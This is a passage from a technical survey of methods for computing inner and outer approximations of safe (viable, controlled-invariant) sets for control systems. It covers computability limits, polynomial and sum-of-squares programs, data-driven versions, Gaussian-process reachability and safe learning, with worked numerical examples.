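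A program can compute only a smaller set from inside. Collins calls a set *robustly viable* if every state in it, including those on its edge, has an input that leads strictly into its interior. Ordinary control invariance also allows the next state to land on the edge. The *robust viability kernel* is the union of all compact robustly viable sets in the interior of the constraint set. Collins proves that it is lower-semicomputable, and that no lower-semicomputable set inside the viability kernel can be larger. He concludes that software that computes inner approximations of viability kernels for nonlinear systems can do no better than the robust kernels.

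The strict condition works because it leaves room for error. If every state of a compact set C can move into the interior of C, then for some single distance ρ, every state can move to a point at least ρ from the edge. A model error smaller than ρ cannot move the next state out of C, so a program can confirm C from a finite approximation of f. The program only has to try sets made of finitely many boxes, at increasing accuracy, to eventually find every set that passes the test. Conversely, any state that the program certifies after finitely many approximations must be safe for all systems that fit them, which amounts to having a margin.

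How much of the safe set the margin removes depends on the system. For x⁺ = 2x + u, the robust kernel is |x| < 0.5, so only the two end points of the safe set are missing. For x⁺ = x + x² at zero offset, the robust kernel is empty. The largest state m of any candidate set would have to move to a smaller state, but it moves to m + m², which is never smaller than m.

The margin ρ in Rungger and Tabuada's inner recursion is a practical form of the same idea for linear systems. They also show that the loss can be made small if the system is controllable. For every tolerance ε, there is then a ρ such that their inner set contains every set that a controller could keep invariant with the state and input limits tightened by ε. Li and Liu mention an older variant for controllable linear systems, in which the next state must lie in a copy of the set shrunk by some factor, instead of at least a fixed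 distance inside the set's edge.

Collins's negative theorem for compact constraint sets is stronger than the example suggests. For any continuous system, it rules out every inner approximation except the empty set, because the program has only approximations of both f and the constraint set. A set of isolated points can lie arbitrarily close to the interval [0, 1], and a slightly altered f can send every point in that set outside it, so no state is safe. The theorem is more pessimistic than most engineering problems warrant, since their limits are usually written down as inequalities. The positive theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the program can confirm that a given box lies wholly inside the limits.

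Another of his examples, x⁺ = 2x on [−1, 1], has 0 as its only safe state. A safe state still exists after any sufficiently small continuous change to the rule, but the change can move it. Adding a constant ε, for instance, moves it to −ε. An engineer with an approximate model can therefore be sure that a safe state exists but cannot certify any particular one.

### How common the bad case is

There is some evidence that zero margins occur outside contrived systems too. It comes from the closely related problem of computing *reachable sets*, the states a system can get to from a given start. Here the asymmetry runs the other way, because a program can confirm after finitely many steps that the system reaches a state but may never be able to rule it out. In a 2005 conference paper, *On the Computability of Reachable and Invariant Sets*, Collins shows that the best computable outer approximation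 is the *chain-reachable set*, which contains every state the system can reach when given arbitrarily small pushes at each step. For his rule with the fourth-power term at ε = 0, the run from −0.25 rises towards 0 and never passes it, but with tiny pushes it gets past 0 and on to 1/3.

The reachable set is computable exactly when the pushes add nothing except perhaps limit points. Fitzsimmons and Liu (2020), in *A Necessary Condition on Chain Reachable Robustness of Dynamical Systems*, looked for a practical test for this condition and report that they did not find one. They found instead that if a continuous map on a connected compact space satisfies the condition from every starting state, all of its fixed points and periodic cycles are stable. This is a very demanding requirement that excludes many ordinary machines, such as a pendulum, which has an unstable fixed point when balanced upright.

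The result is less discouraging for safe sets than it sounds, because it requires robustness from every starting state at once, while a controller needs a margin only in the region where it will operate. For example, the rule x⁺ = x + x² − 0.01 has every state strictly between −1 and 0.1 in its robust viability kernel, even though its fixed point at 0.1 is unstable.

### Exact descriptions and undecidable questions

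These impossibility results apply to programs that can access f only through approximations. A program given the exact formula, with ε as a fraction, can settle the example by checking the sign of ε. Collins notes this, and adds that someone has to specify that the formula is exact, since no program can determine from approximations alone whether a function is a polynomial with rational coefficients. In the 2007 paper he also doubts the value of such exact answers. If approximations cannot settle a question, arbitrarily small changes to the system can change the answer, so it may mean little for a physical machine.

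Even with exact descriptions, some yes-or-no questions are *undecidable*, meaning that no program answers every instance correctly. Collins cites a proof by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli that reachability is undecidable for systems with piecewise-constant derivatives, in which the state moves in a straight line at constant speed until it crosses into another region. In a system without inputs, checking safety is a reachability question, because staying within the limits forever means never reaching a forbidden state.

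Results are much stronger for exactly known linear systems without inputs. *On the Complexity of the Escape Problem for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) studies whether every trajectory that starts in a compact set K, described by polynomial inequalities, eventually leaves it, which happens exactly when the safe set is empty. The paper proves this problem complete for a complexity class, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. *Bounding the Escape Time of a Linear Dynamical System* (2022) gives an explicit bound on how long any trajectory can stay in K if all of them leave. If some trajectory stays longer than the bound, then at least one stays forever.

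Here a finite run does prove something about all future time, which the 160-step run could not. The bound depends on the number of digits needed to write the system down, and for a learned model that number is not finite. Even a simple system can require a very long run. Under the rule x⁺ = x + ε on [0, 1], which becomes linear if a second variable holds the constant 1, the state takes about 1/ε steps to leave the interval. For ε = 2⁻³⁰, which takes about thirty binary digits to write, that is about a billion steps.

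### Hard is not the same as impossible

With an exactly known linear system and polytopic limits, a program can always finish any given round of the polytope recursion, though the projection may take a long time. *On Computing the Shadows and Slices of Polytopes* (2008) links the difficulty of projection to that of *vertex enumeration*, the task of listing all corners of a polytope from its inequalities. It describes the complexity of vertex enumeration as unresolved despite long research.

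*Forbidden vertices* (2013) reports earlier proofs that, given some of the corners of an unbounded polyhedron, it is *NP-hard* to decide whether there is another. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. The paper also proves that it is NP-hard to find the corner that minimises a linear function while avoiding a given list of corners. Neither result implies that computing a safe set is NP-hard, since safe sets inside bounded limits are bounded and the recursion doesn't have to list their corners. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, which a given machine may never come near. A faster computer or an easy instance can get around NP-hardness, but neither makes it possible to certify the state 0 as safe in x⁺ = x + x² from approximate data.

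## From 2013: outer approximations by convex optimisation, from a model and then from data

Collins proved that a program can approximate the safe set from outside, but not that it can do so with a reasonable amount of computation. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (Korda, Henrion and Jones, 2013) replaced the recursion and the grid with a single optimisation problem. The solution is a polynomial, and the states where it is non-negative form an outer approximation of the safe set. A later version uses recorded transitions instead of a model, but no longer guarantees that the result contains the whole safe set.

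### A linear program over functions

A linear program minimises a linear cost subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are usually finitely many numbers, but here they are two continuous functions of the state, v and w. Let X be the constraint set, U the set of admissible inputs and α a discount factor between 0 and 1. The program minimises the integral of w over X, subject to

αv(f(x, u)) ≤ v(x) for every x in X and u in U,

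w(x) ≥ v(x) + 1 and w(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

The dynamics f may be nonlinear, but v and w enter only linearly, so the program has no local minima to get stuck in.

Any v that satisfies the first inequality gives an outer approximation. To see why, take a safe state x₀ and inputs that keep the system in X forever, through the states x₁, x₂ and so on. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

v(x₀) ≥ αv(x₁) ≥ α²v(x₂) ≥ … ≥ αᵗv(xₜ).

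Since v is bounded on X and αᵗ shrinks to zero, the last term tends to zero, so v(x₀) ≥ 0. A state with negative v is therefore unsafe. The inequality must hold for every input because the controller might use any of them.

The function w is at least 1 on the safe set and at least 0 elsewhere, so its integral is at least the volume of the safe set. Korda and colleagues prove that the smallest possible integral equals that volume, though continuous functions may only approach it. Their proof uses a dual program whose unknowns are two distributions of mass. The first is the starting mass, which lies in X with density at most 1. The second is the visit mass, which tracks where the starting mass goes and gives weight αᵗ to a visit at step t. The visit mass in any region must equal the starting mass there plus α times the visit mass that moves there in one step. This equation is linear even when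 f is not. All visit mass must stay in X, so only safe states can hold starting mass, and the largest possible total starting mass is the volume of the safe set.

### A certificate to check by hand

For the system x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5 and |x| ≤ 1, take α = 0.5 and v(x) = 0.25 − x². Then

v(x) − 0.5v(2x + u) = (x + u)² + 0.5(0.25 − u²).

The first term is a square, and the second is non-negative for every admissible input, so v satisfies the inequality. v is non-negative exactly on the safe set, |x| ≤ 0.5. This short calculation proves that no state outside that set is safe, whereas the recursion only approached the set.

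The same v limits how long the system can stay within its limit from an unsafe state. At 0.6, v is −0.11, and each step at least doubles its distance below zero, so after three steps v is at most −0.88. No allowed state has a v below −0.75, so the system must have broken its limit by then. Under the best inputs, it first breaks the limit at the third step.

Korda and colleagues search for such certificates by computer. They restrict v and w to polynomials of a chosen degree and replace each inequality with an identity like the one above, in which the polynomial that has to be non-negative equals a sum of squares plus further sums of squares multiplied by the polynomials that define the limits. Finding the coefficients is a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem over matrices without negative eigenvalues, for which standard solvers exist. The method requires polynomial dynamics and limits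 written as polynomial inequalities.

A polynomial can be non-negative on the allowed region without having such an identity at the chosen degree. The solver may therefore miss a good v, but any v that satisfies the identities exactly is valid, so the computed set contains the true one at every degree. Mihai Putinar proved that a polynomial strictly positive on the region has such an identity at some degree. Raising the degree gives a *hierarchy* of programs whose optimal values approach the true volume.

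The discount factor α can affect the outer approximation when v has low degree. With α = 0.9 in the example above, no quadratic v gives an outer approximation smaller than |x| ≤ 0.93. Korda and colleagues used 0.9 in their discrete-time examples and noticed that the choice made little difference, but their polynomials had degrees from 6 to 12.

### What convergence in volume leaves open

As the degree rises, the volume of the unsafe states in the outer set tends to zero. But an outer set with almost the right volume can still have a thin spike of unsafe states reaching far from the safe set. Volume also cannot distinguish an empty safe set from one that contains a single state, as for x⁺ = 2x.

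Raising the degree never increases the optimal value, but it does not always shrink the set. Since every set contains the safe set, an engineer can intersect all the sets computed so far, and the volume of the intersection outside the safe set also tends to zero.

The optimal value can estimate the safe set's size much less accurately than the computed set approximates the safe set itself. In the one-variable example with α = 0.5, the best quadratic w has an integral of 1.78, although the safe set has length 1 and the corresponding v describes that set exactly.

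These guarantees require exact identities, but a solver works with rounded numbers. *Bounding extreme events in dynamical systems over an infinite time horizon* (2026), which applies the same hierarchy to a reachability problem, calls its numerical results candidate bounds unless a rigorous check confirms the certificate. For this check, it suggests interval arithmetic or rational reconstruction, which turns the rounded coefficients into exact fractions. An unchecked outer set could wrongly exclude a few safe states near its edge.

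### Examples and cost

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. At degree 8, it has 45 coefficients for 2 variables and 125,970 for 12. This is far fewer than the 10²⁴ grid cells for a drone with 12 variables, but fixing the degree limits how closely the polynomial can follow the edge of the set.

The certificates take more computation than v alone because they also involve the inputs. In discrete time, the degree of v(f(x, u)) can also reach the product of the degrees of v and f. The Hénon map in the table below is quadratic and has three states and one input. A degree-8 v for it has 165 coefficients, but the polynomial in the first inequality can have 4,845.

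| System | State variables | Inputs | Degree | Result reported by Korda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, discrete time | 2 | 1 | 8 and 12 | Fairly tight |
| Cathala system | 2 | 0 | 6 and 10 | Relatively tight |
| Julia map | 2 | 0 | 12 | Little gain from higher degrees |
| Hénon map | 3 | 0 or 1 | 8 | Larger set with control |
| Spider-web system | 2 | 0 | 16 | Degree 8 is enough for w |
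| Double pendulum on a cart | 6 | 1 or 2 | 4 | 10 to 110 seconds |

Korda and colleagues give run times only for the double pendulum. The free solver SeDuMi took 110 seconds and the commercial solver MOSEK took 10. At degree 6, MOSEK took 420 seconds, but its solution was too inaccurate to report. They replaced the model's sines and cosines with a third-order Taylor expansion, so the resulting set is an outer approximation for the expanded model, not necessarily for the pendulum. Extending the guarantee to the pendulum would require a bound on the expansion error.

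They conclude that with more than about six states and inputs combined, an engineer needs a low degree or a better solver. In a revised version of the paper, Korda, Henrion and Jones (2016) add that newer kinds of solver should handle much larger problems if the problem is well conditioned, meaning small rounding errors don't change the answer much.

Korda and colleagues leave inner sets to future work. *Inner approximations of the maximal positively invariant set for polynomial dynamical systems* (2019) uses the same hierarchy to compute inner sets for continuous-time systems without inputs. Its proof of convergence in volume requires a condition on the average time trajectories take to leave the constraint set. This average can be infinite even for simple systems. Under the discrete rule x⁺ = x + x², a state x slightly above 0 takes about 1/x steps to leave, and the average of 1/x over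 the interval from 0 to 1 is infinite.

### Recorded transitions in place of a model

*Computing controlled invariant sets from data using convex optimization* (Korda, 2020, first released in 2019) removes the need for a formula for f. The method uses pairs (xᵢ, xᵢ⁺) of a state and the state one step later. The pairs need not form trajectories, and the inputs need not be recorded.

Korda first changes the linear program. Let dist(y) be the distance from y to the constraint set, capped at 1, and let proj(y) be the nearest allowed state. The new program maximises the integral of v over X subject to

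v(x) ≤ dist(f(x, u)) + αv(proj(f(x, u))) for every x in X and u in U.

Suppose that whenever the system leaves the constraint set, it incurs a penalty equal to its distance from the set and then restarts from the nearest allowed state. The inequality's largest solution, v*(x), is the lowest total discounted penalty that a controller can achieve from x. It is zero for safe states and positive for all others. Every v that satisfies the inequality is at most v*, so the states with v ≤ 0 form an outer approximation of the safe set. The 2013 program uses the opposite sign.

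The ideal w in the 2013 program jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the safe set, and polynomials fit jumps poorly. The new ideal function, v*, is continuous if f is continuous and X is convex. If f also has Lipschitz constant L and α is below 1/L, then v* has bounded slope. In the example x⁺ = 2x + u with α = 0.4, v* is 0.83 at the limit x = 1, 0.10 at 0.6 and 0.005 at 0.51. Because v* is so flat near the edge of the safe set, a small error in v can make many unsafe states look safe.

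To use data, Korda writes v as a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as monomials, and requires the inequality only for the recorded pairs:

v(xᵢ) ≤ dist(xᵢ⁺) + αv(proj(xᵢ⁺)).

The input no longer appears. The full inequality must hold for every input, so each record gives one instance of it, whatever the input was. The result is a linear program with one unknown per weight and one inequality per record, plus bounds on v at some extra points to keep the solution finite. It needs no semidefinite constraints and works with functions for which no practical sum-of-squares certificate exists.

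### Why the sampled set may leave out safe states

The inequalities constrain v only at the samples, so v can rise above v* between them. It may then be positive at a safe state, which the computed set would leave out. Korda states that the sampled set is not guaranteed to be an outer approximation.

Missing inputs can cause the same error. In the example, the controller can keep the system in the safe set from 0.49 only with an input between −0.5 and −0.48, which is 2 per cent of the admissible range. If the inputs are random, 100 records from this state have a 13 per cent chance of including no input in that interval. A record of a move from 0.49 to 0.58 requires only that v(0.49) be at most 0.4 times v(0.58), which still allows a value of about 0.03. Without a record of a good input, the data may therefore be insufficient to show that 0.49 is safe.

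A limited number of basis functions cannot match v* exactly, so the computed set can contain unsafe states as well as omit safe ones. The same is true of a set computed on a finite grid.

A Lipschitz constant for f restores the outer guarantee. Suppose every point of the constraint set lies within ε of a sample. Between samples, the inequality can fail by at most ε times a number that depends on the slopes of f and v. The failures can add up along a trajectory, which brings in a factor of 1/(1 − α). Korda therefore accepts every state with

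v(x) ≤ ε[Lip(v)(1 + αL) + L]/(1 − α),

where Lip(v) is the Lipschitz constant of v. This formula is for systems without inputs. With inputs, the samples must cover the combinations of state and input.

The correction can be large. In the example, with 5,000 evenly spaced samples, every combination of state and input is within 0.01 of a sample in each coordinate. Changing both by 0.01 moves the next state by at most 0.03, so L is 3. Even if v equals v* exactly, the threshold becomes 0.12 and the guaranteed outer set is |x| ≤ 0.62, which is 23 per cent too long.

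When no Lipschitz constant is known, Korda suggests fitting v to one part of the data and measuring the largest failure of the inequality on the rest. Raising the threshold accordingly gave an outer set in every numerical test that split the data into equal halves. These results support the method but don't guarantee an outer set, because the inequality may fail by more between the test samples.

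### Bounds and experiments for the data version

Korda proves two kinds of result for states drawn uniformly from the constraint set and inputs drawn uniformly from the admissible range. One is that, with a fixed set of basis functions and continuous dynamics, the volume of wrongly excluded safe states tends to zero with probability one as the number of samples grows. This result gives no convergence rate, so it does not establish how many samples are needed for a given accuracy.

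A bound on the wrongly included unsafe states holds with a chosen probability and applies to polynomials and Lipschitz dynamics. In simplified form, one part of the bound shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/(2(n+1))), where K is the number of samples and n is the number of state variables plus any input variables. Halving this part takes 64 times as many samples for a system with two state variables and no input, and 262,144 times as many for one with six state variables and two inputs. The other part depends on how flat v* is near the edge of the safe set. Korda conjectures that exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable for a method this general, but has no matching lower bound.

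The experimental results were better than such bounds suggest. The main test was the Julia map, which squares a complex number and adds a constant, with the state confined to the unit disc. Korda used 30,000 transitions and compared the results with those of the 2013 method, which used the map's exact formula. Some runs used *radial basis functions*, whose value depends only on the distance from a chosen centre. The table gives both errors as percentages of the area of the safe set.

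| Method | Coefficients in v | Unsafe area included | Safe area excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 method, degree 10 | 66 | 22.4% | 0% |
| Data, degree 10 | 66 | 20.9% | 0% |
| 2013 method, degree 14 | 120 | 15.2% | 0% |
| Data, degree 14 | 120 | 15.0% | 0.0035% |
| Data, degree 20 | 231 | 11.7% | 0.018% |
| Data, radial functions | 600 | 9.1% | 0.024% |
| Data, radial functions | 1,000 | 7.0% | 0.179% |

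More coefficients reduced the unsafe area but let v rise too high between samples, which excluded more of the safe area. With 1,000 radial functions, the correction from held-out data left no safe area excluded. The 2013 method had numerical problems above degree 14, and the data version had them above degree 20. Korda warns that a more careful implementation might improve both, so the table is not a fair comparison of the two methods.

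Korda also stacked copies of the Julia map and mixed their coordinates to make systems with 4, 6, 8 and 10 state variables whose safe sets are known. With 1,600 radial functions and 30,000 transitions, the approximations became looser as the dimension grew, but the share of excluded safe states did not increase. This is mildly surprising because a grid of 30,000 samples in ten dimensions would have fewer than three per axis. Korda attributes the result to the radial functions used, which spread over the whole space, so v can vary little between samples. The result may not carry over to narrower functions or less regular systems.

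A test with control used the Hénon map, 1,000 radial functions and 50,000 transitions with random inputs. The controlled map's true safe set is unknown, so the test could show only that the ordinary set has finer internal structure than the corrected one. Another test, with 600 radial functions and 30,000 transitions, gave valid outer sets for two-variable systems whose dynamics switch abruptly, although the Lipschitz results do not apply to these systems.

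### Sparsity, convergence rates and learning

To split a large system into smaller ones, Schlosser and Korda (2020), in *Sparse decompositions of nonlinear dynamical systems and applications to moment-sum-of-squares relaxations*, look for groups of variables whose motion does not depend on the remaining variables. If the limits separate in the same way, a state is safe exactly when its part in each group is safe. The method then computes an outer set for each group and combines them, and the combined set still converges in volume.

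The largest group determines how much computation is needed. Suppose a power plant with two state variables feeds five districts with two variables each. The system has twelve variables, but each district depends only on itself and the plant, so no group needs more than four. A degree-8 polynomial then has 495 coefficients instead of 125,970. A chain of chemical reactions gains little, because the last reaction depends on all the earlier ones. The results apply to systems without inputs, so they cover a machine with a fixed controller but not the search for the best controller.

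Guaranteed convergence rates have improved, though they remain slow. *Convergence rates of moment-sum-of-squares hierarchies for optimal control problems* (2016) gives an error bound proportional to 1/log log d for discounted optimal control with polynomials of degree d. Halving that bound means going from degree 10 to about 200, and halving it again takes a degree of more than a trillion. *Convergence rates for the moment-SoS hierarchy* (Schlosser, Tacchi and Lazarev, 2024) improves the general bound to 1/log d, so the same two halvings take degrees of 100 and 10,000. Under mild extra assumptions, the bound is proportional to a power of 1/d. The paper derives rates for optimal control, volume computation and the exit points of random processes, so they do not directly apply to the 2013 safe-set program. The actual error can also be smaller than these upper bounds, and the approximations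 in the examples above were often fairly tight at degrees of 8 to 12.

Korda's data version uses one fixed batch of transitions and leaves adaptive sampling to future work. In principle, a learning controller could solve the linear program again whenever new transitions arrive. Each new transition adds an inequality, so the best integral of v can only fall or stay the same. New data therefore tend to enlarge the set by adding safe states that it had left out, whereas methods that learn from failing trajectories shrink an outer set.

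Collecting the data is the harder problem. The bounds assume samples from the whole constraint set, including the 30 per cent of it from which the braking car can no longer stop in time. Collecting those samples is harmless in a simulator, but a real car would crash after each one unless someone stopped it by other means. If the controller collects data only where it estimates that the car is safe, the bounds' assumption no longer holds.

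## From 2014: inner and outer safe sets when the dynamics are learned

A controller that collects data on a real machine needs an inner approximation of the safe set before it has an accurate model. It can obtain one by keeping every model that might be true. Let F(k) be the set of models that are consistent with the engineer's prior knowledge and the first k records. A new record can only rule models out, so F(k + 1) is a subset of F(k).

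### Safe under every model, or under at least one

Each model in F(k) has its own safe set. If the true dynamics are in F(k), the intersection of these sets is an inner approximation of the true safe set and their union is an outer one, as with the unknown offset in x⁺ = x + x² + ε. When a record removes a model, the intersection can only grow, because a state no longer has to be safe under that model to be included. The union can only shrink, because it loses any state that was safe only under the removed model.

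Suppose the braking car travels at 20 m/s and the engineer knows only that its top deceleration a is between 4 and 8 m/s². The car needs 50 m to stop if a is 4 and 25 m if a is 8, so at this speed the inner set contains cars at least 50 m from the wall and the outer set contains cars at least 25 m away. If braking tests far from the wall narrow a to between 5 and 6, these distances become 40 m and 33.3 m. Before the tests, the engineer couldn't tell whether the car could stop in time from 45 m or from 30 m. The tests show that it can from 45 m but not from 30 m.

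The car is an easy case because full braking is the best emergency input under every model, so a controller that follows the 50 m rule can brake fully without knowing a.

### When different models need different inputs

In other systems, an input that keeps the system safe under one model can make it unsafe under another. Suppose x⁺ = 2x + su with |u| ≤ 0.5 and |x| ≤ 1, where s is either 1 or −1, as with a motor that may be wired backwards. If s is 1, the safe set is |x| ≤ 0.5, as before. If s is −1, the safe set is the same, because −u now has the effect that u had when s was 1. The intersection and union of the two safe sets are both |x| ≤ 0.5, so the engineer knows the safe set exactly.

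A controller that doesn't know s still cannot use it. At 0.4, the controller has to push the state down by at least 0.3 to get back to 0.5 or below. If it applies u = −0.3 and s is −1, the next state is 1.1, which breaks the limit. If it applies no input, the next state is 0.8, from which no input can keep the system within the limit under either sign.

The controller can learn s by applying any non-zero input and checking whether the next state lies above or below 2x. Until then it must allow for both signs, and the worse one gives |x⁺| = 2|x| + |u|. Once it knows s, it can hold any state up to 0.5. So it needs a non-zero u with 2|x| + |u| ≤ 0.5, which exists exactly when |x| < 0.25. At 0.2, for example, a test input of 0.05 leads to 0.45 or 0.35, and the controller can then hold the system there. At 0.25, the only input guaranteed to keep the next state within 0.5 is zero, which gives no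 information about s. Waiting makes things worse because the state doubles at each step. If the sensor is noisy, the test input must be large enough for its effect to be distinguished from the noise, which makes the set even smaller.

Many methods impose a stricter condition, that a single feedback rule, which chooses u from x, must keep the next state in a single set under every model. This amounts to treating s as a disturbance that could change at every step. For any rule, one of the two signs gives |x⁺| ≥ 2|x|. A set with a non-zero state would therefore have to contain a state at least twice as far from zero, then one at least four times as far, and so on past the limit, so only {0} satisfies the condition.

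This condition applies to a whole set, and a fixed rule can do better from a particular starting state. Suppose the rule applies u = 0.1 at x = 0.1 and u = −0.3 at x = 0.3. Starting from 0.1, the state stays there if s is −1, and moves to 0.3 and stays there if s is 1, so its position then shows the sign of s. The set {0.1, 0.3} is not invariant under both signs, because from 0.3 with s = −1 the system would move to 0.9.

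The usable set has a radius of 0.5, just under 0.25, or zero, depending on what the controller knows and how the method handles learning. All three sets are inner approximations of the safe set, but only the smaller two come with a controller that works before anyone knows s.

### Gaussian processes and reachability

In 2014, Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues proposed combining Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function. Once fitted to measurements, it estimates the function at every state and gives a standard deviation, which is small near the measurements and grows away from them. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) describes this framework and makes it faster.

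The framework treats everything the model leaves out, such as wind, as a disturbance d. The set D(x) of possible disturbances at x contains all values within three standard deviations of the estimate, which is a 99.7 per cent interval. In discrete time, the recursion for the safety margin becomes

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d in D(x) of Vₖ(f(x, u, d)) }.

The safe set is computed for the case where the disturbance takes its worst possible value after the controller picks its input. A real modelling error does not change from moment to moment in this worst-case way, so the result is an inner approximation of the true safe set, provided that the bound holds and the grid is fine enough. The guarantee holds only with high probability. The 99.7 per cent probability applies to the interval at each state separately, so the probability that the disturbance stays within its intervals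 at every state is lower.

Letting D(x) depend on the state can enlarge the safe set that a controller finds. *Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2017) gives the example ẋ = x − x³ + u, where ẋ is the rate at which x changes, with |u| ≤ 2 and |x| ≤ 2. Suppose the term −x³ is unknown. Over the constraint set, it can be as large as 8 in either direction. A controller that assumes this bound everywhere finds no safe set, because an input of 2 cannot counteract a disturbance of 8. Measurements at the edges show that the unknown term is −8 at x = 2 and 8 at x = −2, so it pushes the state inwards at both. The whole constraint set is therefore safe, even without any input.

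The main obstacle is computing time, because the safe set has to be recomputed whenever the Gaussian process changes. Herbert and colleagues reduce it by splitting the system into parts that they can analyse separately, starting each computation from the previous result, and computing a rough answer on a coarse grid before refining it.

A one-dimensional example shows the second of these, *warm-starting*. For x⁺ = 2x + u + d with |d| ≤ w, the safe set is |x| ≤ 0.5 − w, and each round of the recursion turns a radius r into (r + 0.5 − w)/2. Suppose new data reduce w from 0.1 to 0.05, so the safe radius grows from 0.4 to 0.45. Restarting from the constraint set gives radii of 1, 0.725, 0.588 and 0.519, all still too large. Starting from the old safe set gives 0.4, 0.425, 0.438 and 0.444, and each of these sets is control invariant, so the controller can use it immediately. If w grows instead,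 the old set is too large and the recursion has to shrink it.

Herbert and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables. A grid over all ten with 50 points per axis would have about 10¹⁷ cells, but near hover the model separates into two four-variable parts for the horizontal directions and one two-variable part for the vertical. On a 2015 laptop, updating all three parts took 3.1 hours with the split alone, 22 minutes with warm-starting added, and 2 minutes with all three techniques. Updates averaged 3.4 minutes in the full simulation, where the computer was also running everything else. Two minutes is fast enough to use new data during a flight, but far too slow to react to a gust. The split also requires that no two subsystems each depend on the other, and many machines can't be divided this way.

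During an update, the framework relies on the fact that, for any c ≥ 0, the set of states with a margin V of at least c is invariant under the assumed disturbances. When the quadcopter measures a disturbance outside D(x), it retreats to a smaller set of this kind where the assumed bound still holds.

A simpler simulation, with only height and vertical speed, shows the whole cycle. The quadcopter had to stay between 0.35 m and 2.8 m while a reinforcement-learning controller learned to follow a path up and down. The initial bound on the disturbance was 0.3 m/s². Then a fan on the floor began to push the quadcopter upwards at up to 3 m/s² on average. The quadcopter moved into a smaller set and fitted a new Gaussian process. Computing the new safe set took 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds from scratch. Most of the delay came from collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process. In the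 new model, the wind helped keep the quadcopter off the floor, so the controller let it fly low again.

### Ellipsoids instead of grids

Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid grids by considering only ellipsoids {x : xᵀPx ≤ γ} and linear controllers u = Kx. The system stays in such a set if xᵀPx does not increase anywhere on its edge. They assume dynamics of the form ẋ = Ax + Bu + d(x), with B known and d unknown. One convex program uses recorded data to bound the effect of d at the edge, and a second finds the largest γ and a matching K. The resulting ellipsoid lies inside the safe set but usually doesn't fill it, because the safe set is rarely an ellipsoid and the linear controller is rarely the best one.

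The largest example is a simulated convoy of five cars with nine state variables, four for the gaps and five for the speeds. The safety controller cannot control the second and fifth cars. In a run that started on the edge of the computed set, the controller intervened six times to prevent a collision, for instance by making the first car accelerate when the second came too close. A grid with 50 points per axis would have needed about 2 × 10¹⁵ points in total.

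One version of the method uses a Lipschitz constant. It needs data with gaps no larger than some δ, and its set can extend only δ beyond the convex hull of the data, which makes exploration slow. A second version uses a Gaussian process and has no such limit, but its set is safe only with a chosen probability, such as 99.73 per cent.

### Choosing where to start the next experiment

In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023), Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues study a setting in which the experimenter repeatedly picks a starting state and watches the system for T steps. Most of their results concern systems without inputs or with a fixed controller. In these systems the experimenter chooses only the starting state, so the difficulty with the unknown sign does not arise. A starting state is acceptable if the system stays within its limits for T steps under every remaining model.

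For example, let x⁺ = ax with |x| ≤ 1 and a between 0.5 and 2. A one-step experiment can start anywhere in |x| ≤ 0.5, and a two-step experiment anywhere in |x| ≤ 0.25, because a might be 2. If the experimenter starts at 0.5 and sees 0.75, a must be 1.5. One-step experiments can then start anywhere in |x| ≤ 0.67 and two-step experiments in |x| ≤ 0.44.

The only state that is safe forever is 0, because a is greater than 1. The start at 0.5 was acceptable only because the experiment stopped after one step. For a finite T, the computed sets are therefore inner approximations of the set of states from which the system stays safe for T steps, but they may contain states outside the safe set. This is adequate when an experimenter can stop and reset the machine, but not when the system has to keep running, like an aircraft in flight.

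For linear systems x⁺ = Ax with n state variables, Ahmadi and colleagues obtain these sets from convex programs:

| Horizon | Assumption about A | Computed set | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Lies in a polytope | Exact, by linear programming | At most n |
| Two steps | Lies in an ellipsoid | Exact, by semidefinite programming | Usually n/2, rounded up |
| Forever | Every candidate is stable | Inner approximation, by semidefinite programming | Usually one |

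Duality reduces the one-step case to a linear program. Keeping the next state within one limit h·x ≤ b requires the largest value of h·Ax over all candidate matrices A to be at most b. For a fixed x, finding that value is a linear program in A. Its dual is a minimisation, so any feasible dual solution with a value of at most b guarantees that the limit holds. The conditions on that solution are jointly linear in x and the dual variables, so solving one linear program finds both.

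The numbers of trajectories follow from counting equations. The matrix A has n² unknown entries, and each observed step gives n equations, so n steps from suitable states determine it. Each two-step trajectory gives twice as many equations. These counts assume measurements without noise. If the safe experiments cannot determine A, the one-step algorithm proves that no safe experiments could, whatever the horizon.

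The last row assumes stability, meaning that without any control the state would shrink to zero under every candidate matrix. This excludes most of the systems where a safe set matters most, such as x⁺ = 2x + u. Ahmadi and colleagues extend some results to noisy measurements, to nonlinear systems with a bounded nonlinear part, and, for one step, to systems with inputs.

### Pessimistic and optimistic policies

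A machine that nobody can reset has to learn during one continuous run. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) treats this case by approximating a set of policies instead of a set of states. A policy here is a plan for H steps that chooses each input based on the current state. The controller starts in a small region X where a known rule keeps the system safe under every remaining model. A policy is *pessimistically* safe if it respects all limits and ends in X under every remaining model. It is *optimistically* safe if it does so with a small extra margin ε under at least one of them.

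The pessimistic policies are an inner approximation of the truly safe ones, and the optimistic policies are an outer approximation of those that are safe with margin ε. The controller executes only pessimistic policies, and it looks among them for one that, under at least one remaining model, would take the system to a state with a large model error bound.

Such a plan may not lead where the controller expects, because the model is uncertain. If the system gets close to the expected state, the controller records data where its model was poor. If the system ends up elsewhere, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the records show where. Prajapat and colleagues turn this into a proof. If the model is accurate to within ε_c along the path and the noise is at most η, then the planned and real paths differ after h steps by at most

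(ε_c + η)(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹),

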